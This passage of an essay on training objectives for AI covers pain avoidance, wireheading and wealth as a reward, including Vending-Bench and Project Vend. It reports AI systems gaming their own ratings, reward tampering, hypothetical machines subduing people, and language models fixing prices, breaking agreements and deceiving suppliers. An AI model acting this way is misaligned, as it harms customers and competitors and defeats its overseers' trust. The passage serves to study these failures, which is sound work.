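Something similar happened to Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries in many fields. Eurisko could change its own rules for judging what was worth doing. Yampolskiy recounts that Lenat often came in to find it idle, because during the night it had begun to rate making no errors as highly as making productive discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing.

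The cupboard row shows another weakness of pain as the only objective. Once the robot finds a place where nothing can hurt it, its return is 0, the maximum, so it has no reason to keep working or to gain new skills or knowledge. The policy gradient rule also stops changing the network, because each change is proportional to the return.

How much a pain-avoiding robot learns depends on how hard it is to avoid pain in its surroundings, and few real places stay harmless. If a flat battery hurts, the robot must find the charger, and if people keep moving the charger, it must learn to predict where they put it. On the deck of a ship, it would have to learn a good deal about waves.

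Animals in pain don't usually look for an off switch, partly because pain is only one of the drives that stand in for their fitness. Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012) explain why an animal needs pain in *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. The most direct objective for survival has only two values, "alive" and "dead". A single learner can't use it, because it has never been dead and can't predict what leads to death. Pain gives the individual a rough indication that it is moving towards death, and pleasure that it is moving away. Potapov and colleagues regard curiosity as another survival heuristic, because an agent that had to discover for itself that knowledge is useful might die first.

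These heuristics are sometimes wrong. Someone with appendicitis must accept the pain of an operation to stay alive, and does so out of an abstract fear of death. A machine with only the pain signal would have no such fear. Potapov and colleagues point out that even an agent with well-chosen heuristics still aims to maximise the function it was given, not to survive. The shutdown example is an extreme case, since a signal that evolved to keep animals alive gives the robot a reason to end its existence.

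### Pain as distance from a set point

A body needs its temperature, blood sugar and water to stay within narrow limits, so harm can come from too much as well as too little. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn this into a reward. They describe the body's state by a list of variables h₁, h₂ and so on, each with an ideal value, or set point, h*. The drive D is a measure of how far the body is from all its set points:

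D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The reward for an event is how much it reduces the drive, r = D(before) − D(after). The constants n and m determine how quickly large deviations come to matter more than small ones, and the theory requires n > m > 1.

With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that is 4 units short of food but has enough water has a drive of 16. A meal of one unit lowers the drive to 9, so the reward is 7. The same meal gives a reward of only 3 to an animal that is 2 units short, whose drive falls from 4 to 1. If the hungrier animal is also 4 units short of water, the meal lowers its drive from 22.6 to 18.4, and the reward is about 4.3. Thirst therefore reduces the reward from food, and Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which one need suppresses another in this way. An animal with no shortage gets a reward of −1 for the same meal, because the meal leaves it with one unit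 too much food.

This reward turns out to be pain avoidance in another form. If Dₜ is the drive at time t, the discounted rewards add up to

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, its drive at the start, so to maximise its rewards it must minimise the discounted sum of its future drives. This is the original formula with the drive as the damage signal. This holds only if γ is below 1. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the difference between the first drive and the last, so an animal that nearly starved along the way would do as well as one that ate regularly, if both started and ended with the same drive.

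If designers rewarded a robot for repairing injuries, it could injure itself to collect the reward. Discounting also prevents this under the homeostatic rule. If leaving the set point gives a reward of −4 now, returning on the next step gives a discounted reward of 4 × 0.99 = 3.96, so the round trip has a total reward of −0.04.

The shutdown problem remains. A hungry agent has a reason to go on, because eating will be rewarding. But for an agent at its set point, D₀ is 0, so by the formula its return can't rise above 0. If shutdown also counts as 0 and some future hunger is unavoidable, shutdown is better than going on. Designers can avoid this by treating shutdown as a bodily state with an empty battery. If that state has a drive of 16 forever, entering it from the set point gives a return of −16. Death is likewise a very large deviation from the set point for animals.

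Keramati and Gutkin use the theory to explain why animals sometimes act before anything is wrong. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a distinctive cue each day and then injected them with alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. The drop faded over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to heat up in advance. A simulated agent with the homeostatic reward learned the same response, although its only options were to heat up or do nothing. The simulation shows that the theory can produce such behaviour, but it is weak evidence that brains work this way.

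Other simulations suggest how a learner could avoid deadly states without experiencing them first. An agent began 30 units from its set point and moved one unit at a time, at first in random directions. Over a million steps it never got more than 40 units away. Random movement rarely produces long runs in one direction, and each step outwards hurts a little, so the agent learns to turn back. This works only when harm grows gradually, so it would not teach an agent to avoid a cliff, which does no harm until the agent goes over it.

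The theory also allows for errors in sensing. Food takes time to digest, so an animal has to estimate from taste how much a mouthful will help. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, thirsty animals learned to work for water in the mouth, but not for the same amount put directly into the stomach, although both relieve thirst. Animals also seek saccharin, which has no calories. The proof that seeking rewards keeps the body stable holds only if the estimate is right on average. When the model gives tasty food a bonus that doesn't depend on need, the simulated animal keeps eating beyond its set point, which resembles human overeating. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) combines this kind of reward with deep learning to study eating over longer periods.

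### The dark-room problem

If an animal spends most of its time near its set points, large deviations from them are unlikely. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy theory builds on this, holding that organisms act to minimise surprise, which in information theory is −log p, where p is the probability of an observation. For an animal that is well fed 99% of the time and starving 1% of the time, being well fed has a surprise of 0.01 bits and starving about 6.6 bits. Keramati and Gutkin argue that their drive, D, is the same quantity as surprise if the probability of a bodily state is proportional to e^(−D).

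The standard objection is that the best way to avoid surprises would be to stay in a dark, silent room, yet animals play and explore. In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), Friston replies that surprise depends on what the agent expects. A dark room makes the senses predictable, but a creature that expects light, food and company will find the room very surprising and leave. Some animals do live in caves, but they have evolved to expect darkness.

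The reply answers the objection, but it shifts most of the explanation to the expectations. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) counts an inborn aversion to low blood sugar and dehydration among them, though in everyday language these are wants. Thornton, the information theorist in the conversation, worries that the theory becomes true by definition if it may assume any expectations it needs. Friston accepts the tautology and compares it to natural selection, where the animals that exist are the ones fit to exist. Clark, the philosopher, thinks the theory reveals a real unity among living things, but he notes that it is compatible with very many ways of life.

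That tolerance is a bigger problem for an engineer than for a biologist, who can find out what a bat or a person expects. A robot's designers would have to write its expectations themselves, so they would still be choosing its objective even if it only minimised surprise. The robot would clean floors if it firmly expected them to be clean, but would stay in a cupboard if it expected to be undisturbed there. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) similarly distinguishes agents without built-in preferences, which only come to know their environment better, from agents with preferences, which also act to get what they prefer.

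### Learning separately what to avoid

A standard reinforcement learner adds rewards and penalties into one number, so a large enough reward can cancel any penalty. Biologists have some evidence that brains use a separate system for punishment. *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (Elfwing and Seymour, 2017) introduces an algorithm called MaxPain to test whether this separation might have a computational advantage.

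Their argument starts from Q-learning, which predicts how well things will go after an action if the agent makes the best choices from then on. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in four steps along a ledge or in eight steps by a detour. With a reward of 1 for the goal and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the ledge is worth 0.73 and the detour 0.48. These values ignore the chance of falling because a robot that makes the best choices never falls, though one that is still learning sometimes does.

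MaxPain therefore learns a second prediction, of how badly things could go if the robot then made the worst choices. A fall scores −1. On the ledge, the robot could fall on its second step, so the prediction is −0.9. On the detour, it could fall on its sixth step at the earliest, so the prediction is −0.59. If the robot adds the two predictions for each route, the ledge scores −0.17 and the detour −0.11, so it takes the detour. MaxPain scales the predictions before combining them, which lets designers make the robot more or less careful. Elfwing and Seymour tested the algorithm in a grid world and in a version of the mountain car problem, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. It substantially improved early exploration and learning and made behaviour much safer. The advantage should be largest early in learning, when the agent makes most of its mistakes.

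*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* suggests that a separate punishment system could also limit how large losses get. A robot with such a system could reject a plan that might destroy it, however large the predicted reward.

Later versions moved from grids to robots with cameras. *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024) describes a successor that steers a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, through mazes. As an agent gets better at avoiding pain, it has fewer painful experiences to learn from, so the system sorts its experiences into two memories, one for learning about rewards and the other for learning about punishments.

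In these systems the two halves learn independently and meet only when the robot chooses an action. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, let them influence each other during learning. The half that seeks the goal pays a cost for differing from the half that avoids pain:

reward − (1/η) × (difference between the two policies)

When η is large, the cost is small and the robot heads straight for the goal. As η shrinks, its routes become more cautious. The link caused trouble early in learning, when each half was confident about things it had hardly tried. The robot took shortcuts close to obstacles, and information about collisions barely spread to neighbouring places. Wang and Uchibe fixed this by mixing some random choice into the policy that each half learns from.

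They then tested the method on a simulated TurtleBot in three mazes, with a reward of +5 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for each collision. A standard deep Q-learning system took the longest routes and collided most often. The 2024 method found efficient routes, but its collision rate varied more, particularly in the hardest maze. The new method learned slightly more slowly at first but eventually had steadier collision rates and routes of competitive length. The evidence is modest, since it comes from five runs per method in simulation. Wang and Uchibe also tuned their own method for these experiments, while the older methods used the best settings from an earlier study.

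Besides avoiding pain, each of these robots gets a reward for reaching a goal. Without that reward, it would have no reason to enter the maze. The experiments therefore support pain avoidance as a separate part of an objective, but not as the whole objective.

### Why animals can't switch pain off

Branwen argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that pain is useful because it is unpleasant. Pain that worked like a warning light would be less unpleasant, but people could ignore it. People make plans from predictions that can be wrong. Pain keeps adding up regardless of the plan, so a bad plan gradually becomes too unpleasant to continue.

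He considers an imaginary mind that enjoys whatever its plan requires, such as running across burning sand to reach water. This is fine if the water is where the mind expects it to be. If the water is further away or doesn't exist, nothing stops the runner before it is crippled, because it enjoys running on the sand.

Pain normally protects people from injury. Those born without it injure themselves badly, and people with leprosy or diabetes can lose fingers and toes because they don't notice wounds. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare genetic condition, regularly burns or cuts herself doing housework, and she nearly left it too late to get a damaged hip treated. After a lobotomy or on morphine, some people report that their pain is as strong as ever but no longer bothers them. So people can sense damage without minding it, and only minding it leads them to protect their bodies.

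The clearest evidence comes from an attempt by Paul Brand, a doctor who treated leprosy, to build artificial pain. He spent years working on gloves and socks that measured pressure and heat and warned the wearer. His patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and the damage would come later. When his team added electric shocks, patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again, even though they understood the risk and had good reason to protect their hands.

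A pain signal that can't be removed also has drawbacks. Chronic pain continues after it has stopped being useful, and the sufferer can't turn it off. Similarly, a robot whose pain sensor is stuck at 1 receives the same penalty whether it works or hides, so the penalty no longer helps it choose between them. It only gives the robot more reason to switch itself off or break the sensor.

### Signal tampering and the delusion box

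A machine may be able to do what Brand's patients did. The cleaning robot gets 0.3 for each step of work and loses 0.1 per step to knocks, so its work is worth +20. If it cuts the wire to its bumper sensor, the knocks no longer count and the same work is worth +30. The reward for work kept the robot from switching itself off, but it doesn't keep the robot from cutting the wire. The robot will then go on cleaning and get dented without detecting the damage.

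This is signal tampering, also called wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s by James Olds and Peter Milner. They put electrodes into the reward centres of rats' brains and gave the rats a lever to switch on the current. The rats kept pressing it and gave up food, water and sleep. Eurisko produced a milder case. It tracked which rules had contributed to good results, and one rule did nothing except find highly rated rules and add itself to the list of rules that had suggested them. Yampolskiy reports that this rule got a very high rating.

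In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied the problem theoretically by giving agents a "delusion box". The box sits between the agent and the world, and the agent can program it to show any observations. Whether the box is useful to the agent depends on what the agent maximises.

| Agent | What it tries to get | What the box offers it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | High rewards, which are part of what it observes | The highest reward at every step |
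| Goal-seeking | A goal that it recognises from its observations | The sight of the goal achieved |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | A scene that never changes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Information about its environment | Nothing, because it already knows what the box will show |

A pain avoider belongs in the top row, and its highest reward is a damage reading of 0. The prediction seeker ends up with something very like the dark room. Only the knowledge seeker has no use for the box, but it isn't safe from every kind of tampering. Yampolskiy also summarises a related paper by the same two researchers about agents that can change their own code. It concludes that goal-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents will both do so if the environment puts enough pressure on them. The only agent certain to refuse is one whose only goal is to preserve its original code, and such an agent would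 be no use for a job like cleaning floors.

One defence is to put the signal where the agent can't reach it. Lenat did this with Eurisko by separating the code that judged results from the code the program could change. LeCun's fixed cost module follows the same idea. Yampolskiy expects this defence to work for early systems but not for very capable ones, which might break the protection or persuade someone to remove it.

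Another defence changes what the agent evaluates when it plans. Suppose the robot predicts what will happen if it cuts the wire. If it scores the predicted readings, it will cut the wire, because they are all zero. If it scores the predicted dents instead, it will leave the wire alone, because the knocks would continue and get worse. Yampolskiy cites Bill Hibbard, who expects agents whose objectives refer to the state of the world to be more resistant to this kind of tampering. These agents are hard to train, because dents and readings increase together as long as the sensor works. Designers would have to include training situations where the sensor fails and an independent inspection supplies the score.

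### Caution, threats and Smart's objection

A robot that resists tampering and can't switch itself off can reduce pain in two ways, by doing less or by making its surroundings safer.

In practice, agents that try to avoid pain commonly do less. Takumi Aotani's *報酬と罰を考慮した安全な強化学習* ("Safe reinforcement learning with reward and punishment") describes a task in which a robot had to push an object. A standard method failed to learn the task because it emphasized safety too much. A method that combined rewards and punishments differently learned the task with the same level of safety, so the failure came from how the standard method combined them, not from the level of safety. Caution can also outlast the danger. If a chair once fell on a robot in a corridor, the robot may avoid the corridor forever and never learn that the chair is gone.

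Designers can offset the pain of some contact with another reward. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained a robot with a penalty for hard impacts and a curiosity reward for impacts it could not yet predict well. The researchers had to limit the curiosity reward because otherwise violent collisions would have been acceptable as long as they were surprising. A larger curiosity reward made the task easier to learn but raised the average force of the impacts.

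Making the surroundings safer is more worrying in a capable machine. If children kick the robot, it can reduce its pain by locking them out. If people deliver the penalties, they are also a source of pain, and Yampolskiy mentions that a system might subdue or kill them to control its reward. A set point doesn't fully prevent this, because an agent that is already comfortable can still gain by reducing the risk of future discomfort. At γ = 0.99, lowering the chance of a knock from 1% to 0.1% per step is worth 0.9, so the robot will lock the door if doing so reduces its reward by less than that.

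Several designs reduce the incentive. At γ = 0.5 the same improvement is worth only 0.018, so a short-sighted robot gains little from a lock, but it also plans its work badly. A rule that ignores any risk of 1% or less removes the gain, but the robot will occasionally be knocked. Designers can also penalize the robot for the harm its precautions do to others. This addresses the cause more directly than the other two designs, but it requires someone to measure that harm.

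If the objective is to minimize all suffering, the results can be much worse. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart raised this objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering is what matters morally. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before they die, so using the weapon would reduce total suffering, and on this view the ruler would have a duty to use it. As in the shutdown example, a world without life scores higher, with a total of 0, than one with any pain in it, which has a negative total.

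Smart was responding to Karl Popper, who had urged governments to relieve misery before trying to make people happy. Popper offered this as one principle among several, so Smart's objection doesn't clearly refute him. It does apply to a powerful enough machine with a single objective, because the machine has no other principles to stop it.

Minimizing the average suffering of living people instead of the total would not help, since killing the person who suffers most would lower the average. A machine that minimizes only damage to itself has no reason to kill others for their own good, but it also has no reason to help them. A ban on killing that no amount of suffering can outweigh would rule out Smart's weapon, but the machine could still painlessly stop people from having children, which would also end suffering after a generation.

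An objective that counts the good things in life as well as the bad handles both cases, as paying the robot for its work did, provided that lives have a positive total on the designers' scale. Many ordinary lives may not have a positive total if the scale weights an hour of pain a hundred times as heavily as an hour of pleasure.

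## Wealth creation as the objective

An objective that weighs good things against bad ones needs a common unit, and people already use money as one. A designer could give a machine a bank account and set its reward at each step to the change in the balance, so that the rewards add up to its total profit. This avoids the worst problem with pain as an objective, which is that a machine can succeed by switching itself off or hiding, since a machine that does either earns nothing. But a machine can increase its bank balance without creating wealth.

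### Creation and capture

Suppose the cleaning robot's owner runs it as a business. An office would pay up to $80 for a clean floor, the owner charges $50, and the job uses $30 worth of electricity and supplies. The owner gains $20 and the office gains $30, so the job has created $50 of wealth. More generally,

owner's gain = wealth created − gain to everyone else

The owner can therefore gain more either by creating more wealth or by leaving less of it for other people.

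| What the robot does | Owner's gain | Gain to everyone else | Wealth created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the office | +$20 | +$30 | +$50 |
| Cleans the office but saves $5 by pouring dirty water into a stream, which does $60 of damage | +$25 | −$30 | −$5 |
| Spends $10 on publishing a cleaning method that saves other firms $500 | −$10 | +$500 | +$490 |
| Bills the office $50 for a job it didn't do | +$50 | −$50 | $0 |

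Of these, the false bill is best for the owner's balance and publishing the method is worst, even though publishing creates by far the most wealth.

Forged money would raise the balance just as the false bill would. Yampolskiy treats counterfeiting as a human form of wireheading. Money is meant to measure the value of goods and services, and a counterfeiter produces the measure without producing the goods or services. He also counts paid-for product reviews and fake brand-name goods as wireheading. A machine that could edit the bank's records could raise its balance without forging money.

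The $80 in the example also depends on how much money the office has. A medicine for a disease of poor people might save many lives but earn little, because the patients can't pay much for it. So even if the accounts included every harm and benefit at the price people would pay, the objective would still give more weight to what rich people want.

### How much to risk

The designer also has to decide how the machine should treat risk. Suppose it can bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and a win pays as much as the stake. If the machine stakes a fraction f of its money on heads, a win multiplies its wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. On average, one bet multiplies its wealth by

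0.6(1 + f) + 0.4(1 − f) = 1 + 0.2f

Expected wealth is highest when f = 1, so a machine that maximises it stakes everything. If it does this 20 times, its expected wealth grows about 38-fold, but it goes broke the first time it loses. The average is high only because roughly one machine in 27,000 (a probability of 0.6²⁰) wins all 20 bets and ends up with about a million times its starting money.

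Because standard reinforcement learning maximises an expected sum, a designer who simply sets the reward to profit in dollars is asking for this behaviour.

The usual alternative is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. The machine then never stakes everything, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. The expected growth per bet is

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

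The growth rate g is highest where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2, a stake of 20% of wealth. At that stake, g is about 0.02, so wealth typically grows by about 2% per bet. To train a machine this way, designers can set each reward to the logarithm of the ratio of new wealth to old wealth.

A machine that wrongly believes the coin lands heads 70% of the time will stake 40% of its wealth. Its growth rate is then −0.0024, so it loses money on a favourable bet because it stakes too much.

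| What the machine maximises | Stake | $100 after 100 bets with 60 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wealth | 100% | $0 |
| Expected log wealth, believing 60% | 20% | $749 |
| Expected log wealth, believing 70% | 40% | $78 |

Maximising expected wealth can be sensible when the bets are independent. Suppose an owner divides $1 million among a million machines, and each machine stakes everything it has on its own coin in every round. After 20 rounds, about 37 machines will still have money, with about $38 million between them. If all the machines bet on the same coin, the owner will almost certainly lose everything. Copies of one AI model are likely to make the same mistakes, so they may be closer to the single-coin case.

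### Why accurate beliefs make money

In 1956 John Kelly, who worked at Bell Labs, connected the growth of a gambler's wealth with information theory. His result is easy to derive for the coin. Let p be the true probability of heads and q the probability that the machine believes, and suppose that q is at least one half. A machine that maximises expected log wealth at even odds stakes 2q − 1, so a win multiplies its wealth by 2q and a loss by 2(1 − q). Its growth rate is

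p ln(2q) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − q))

With correct beliefs, q would equal p. Subtracting the actual growth rate from the growth rate with correct beliefs gives

lost growth = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the error in a set of probabilities. It is zero only if q = p. For a true chance of 60% and a belief of 70%, it is 0.0226, slightly more than the 0.0201 that the machine could have gained with the right belief.

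Under the logarithmic penalty for weather forecasts, wrong probabilities increase a forecaster's average penalty by exactly this amount, if both calculations use the same logarithm base. So making money and predicting well are the same objective for this gambler. The equality depends on the gambler choosing stakes by Kelly's rule and having no influence on how the coin lands.

Even odds correspond to a belief of 50%, which has an error of 0.0201. The machine that believes 60% makes money because its belief is closer to the truth than the odds are. The machine that believes 70% loses money because, by this measure, 70% is further from the truth than 50% is.

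Economists have used similar reasoning to argue that markets select for accurate beliefs. Suppose two gamblers with $100 each bet against each other on the same coin, and both maximise expected log wealth. Anna believes 60% and Ben believes 70%. The market's probability is the average of their beliefs, weighted by their wealth, so it starts at 65%. After each toss, a gambler's wealth is multiplied by the probability he or she gave to the outcome, divided by the market's probability. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, Anna has about 90% of the money. (This is the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, with shares of wealth in place of the probabilities of hypotheses.)

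Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 2006 that this holds quite generally if people are equally patient and can bet on every possible outcome, but that it can fail when some bets aren't available. Patience matters because people spend money as well as invest it. If Anna spends 3% of her wealth after each toss and Ben spends nothing, Ben ends up with nearly everything, because Anna's better beliefs give her an advantage of only about 2.3% per toss.

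The market also selects only the best of the beliefs already present, and only beliefs about things that affect someone's earnings. A machine that maximises wealth has good reason to learn when an office needs cleaning, and equally good reason to learn which offices it can overcharge because they never check their bills.

### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum, a computer scientist at the NEC Research Institute, used a market to assign credit inside a single learning system. He called the system Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996). *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version.

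Hayek consists of many small programs, called agents, each with its own wealth. They take turns working on a puzzle, and an auction decides whose turn it is. Each agent simulates its moves and estimates how much the resulting situation would be worth. It bids that amount, or all its wealth if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, makes its moves and collects any reward for solving the puzzle. It also receives the winning bid in the next auction.

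Suppose three agents win in turn with bids of 2, 5 and 8, and the third solves the puzzle for a reward of 10. The first agent pays 2 and receives 5, the second pays 5 and receives 8, and the third pays 8 and receives 10. The bids act as a value function. The first agent never receives the reward, but it makes a profit of 3 because it left the puzzle in a state that another agent would pay for.

Agents that grow rich create mutated copies of themselves, give them starting capital and take a share of their profits, usually a tenth. Each agent also pays a tiny tax on the computing it uses. The system deletes agents whose wealth falls below their starting capital.

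Baum and Durdanovic mainly tested Hayek on Blocks World, where a learner has to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time, with little room to put blocks down. It gets a reward only if the copy is correct when it declares it has finished. Starting from random programs and one-block problems, Hayek learned to solve almost all random problems with stacks 200 blocks high. Genetic programming, which evolves whole programs, reliably solved stacks of at most four or five blocks. A neural network trained by temporal difference learning managed stacks of four, or eight when given a hand-written function that counted the correctly placed blocks. Some of Hayek's runs had this function too. Hayek also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube and solved 15 puzzles from the game Rush Hour.

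The market worked because of three rules: some agent always owns the puzzle, every sale is voluntary, and whatever one agent pays, another receives. Under these rules, trading can't increase the agents' total wealth. If the agents accept only profitable deals, a new agent can make money only by increasing the reward the whole system earns from the puzzle.

Baum and Durdanovic tested this by breaking the rules. When they let money come from nowhere, the agents learned to exploit the source and stopped solving the hard problems. When money leaked out too quickly, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents. In other runs, they picked the winner of each auction at random, with better odds for higher bids, so outbidding everyone else no longer guaranteed that the owner would keep the puzzle. These runs never got past six blocks, even with the counting function, and made no progress on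 the Rubik's cube.

John Holland's classifier systems, an older design, usually divided the reward among all the agents active when it arrived. An agent could then profit just by being active at that moment, even if it made the system perform worse. Baum and Durdanovic also list Eurisko among the systems without property rights, which is consistent with how one of its rules got a high rating by adding its name to other rules' successes.

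In *Economy of Minds* (2026), Qi, Qu and colleagues rebuilt the Hayek machine with language models. All the agents share one fixed model and differ only in their prompts. Each prompt has a price for taking a turn, and a generator replaces bankrupt prompts with new ones. On a set of mathematics problems, agents limited to short answers improved from 15.9% to 57.0%, while the same model without the limits has an official score of 51.9%. The gain over the starting score is more certain than the advantage over the unrestricted model, because 57.0% was the best result in the team's analysis of variations and the mean was 43.9%. When the team added a generalist agent with every tool to a finance task, it didn't take over, and the specialists kept growing.

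In both systems, wealth is a way of dividing up credit, and people still decide which puzzles pay. A machine that trades in the human economy can't rely on the three rules. Nobody owns the stream in the cleaning example, forgers can create money, and people sign contracts they would refuse if they knew all the facts. In each case, an agent can earn money without contributing anything.

### Agents told to make money

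In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing AI on its ability to make money. A system would get $100,000 and a few months to make $1 million on an online retail platform. It would have to find a product, negotiate with a manufacturer and sell the goods, with little human help.

Backlund and Petersson built a much smaller business test, *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine. Ordering drinks and setting prices is easy, but the model has to keep doing both sensibly over a long period, and the early models often got worse over time. The researchers also note that an ability to acquire capital could be used for harm.

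Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and scores it on its bank balance after a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model faces suppliers who try to take advantage of it, and it has to pay a daily fee, so doing nothing loses money. The newest results, from September 2026, are in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*.

| Model | Average final balance |
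|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

In February, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, according to Futurism. Progress has therefore been quick, but small differences in the table may be due to chance, because each average comes from only five or six runs. Opus 5's average has a margin of about $2,100 either way on the leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra's 31-fold gain is larger than the tenfold gain Suleyman asked for, but its customers weren't real, and it is easier to multiply $500 than $100,000.

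Other researchers have built similar tests for online shops and supermarkets. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that we can learn little from a final balance about why an agent succeeded or failed. Some of these tests also trace gains and losses to particular actions.

### Price-fixing and deceit

Andon Labs also runs an Arena, where several models have machines at the same location and can email each other. In July 2026 it tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and *Inc. Russia* describes one price agreement between them. Sol proposed that nobody should sell drinks, which cost them $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, so Opus also cut its price to $2.14. Sol then complained to the management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus.

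Opus proposed or joined price cartels in all six runs. It broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. It also invented cheaper offers to get lower prices from suppliers. It offered competitors wholesale discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused.

Models from the same company have behaved differently. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview formed cartels and lied about paying refunds, while Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the next model planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. The three newest models, tested in September, didn't collude, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it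 hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of not mentioning duplicate shipments.

These results don't show that dishonesty raises earnings. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less, but Andon Labs suspects that memory problems lowered its earnings. At its highest effort setting, the model wrote so much reasoning that it had to summarise its memory more than twice as often, and it forgot things. In an Arena result cited by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) mentions Opus 5's $11,182 together with the broken agreements, but that balance comes from the single-player test. A more informative test would be to run one model many times, with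 and without a rule against lying, and compare the balances.

The models also recognized that they were in a simulation, and the Arena's management never acted on complaints. A person who bluffs in a board game may be honest at work. Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, replies that nobody has shown today's models can reliably distinguish a simulation from real work. That is a fair reason to investigate, but it isn't evidence that the models would behave the same way in a real shop.

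### A real shop

Anthropic's model had nearly the opposite problem when it ran a real shop. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, which began in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 sold goods from a small refrigerator and some baskets in the company's San Francisco office. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, included the sentence "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0". The model, nicknamed Claudius, lost money anyway. Employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

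Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) also describes a second phase, with newer models and better tools. Claudius could see what it had paid for each item and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic considers these procedures one of the most useful changes.

A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80%, but tripled refunds and doubled store credit. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It sometimes spent the night exchanging messages with Claudius about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite the chief executive.

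The agents also nearly broke the law without meaning to. They were ready to sign a contract to sell onions in January at a fixed price until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered to pay an employee $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage, to act as a security guard. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* who tested the system talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

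Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the model to be helpful, which made it too eager to please customers. The company hadn't trained it to run a shop, so profit was only an instruction in its prompt. Vending-Bench likewise uses a model's balance only to score it, without training it. These tests show how models trained for other purposes behave when told to make money. Researchers have to train a model on its earnings to find out what wealth does as a training objective.

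### Training on sales

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) came close to using wealth creation as the training objective. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. One training method made the model more likely to write pitches like the one most customers preferred. The other also trained the model to predict the customers' comments on both pitches.

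Afterwards, another model checked pitches for new products against the original descriptions for false claims. For example, one trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the description didn't mention the material. "Sales" below means how often customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's, with 50% as a tie.

| Model and training | Sales | Pitches with misrepresentation, before and after |
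|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |

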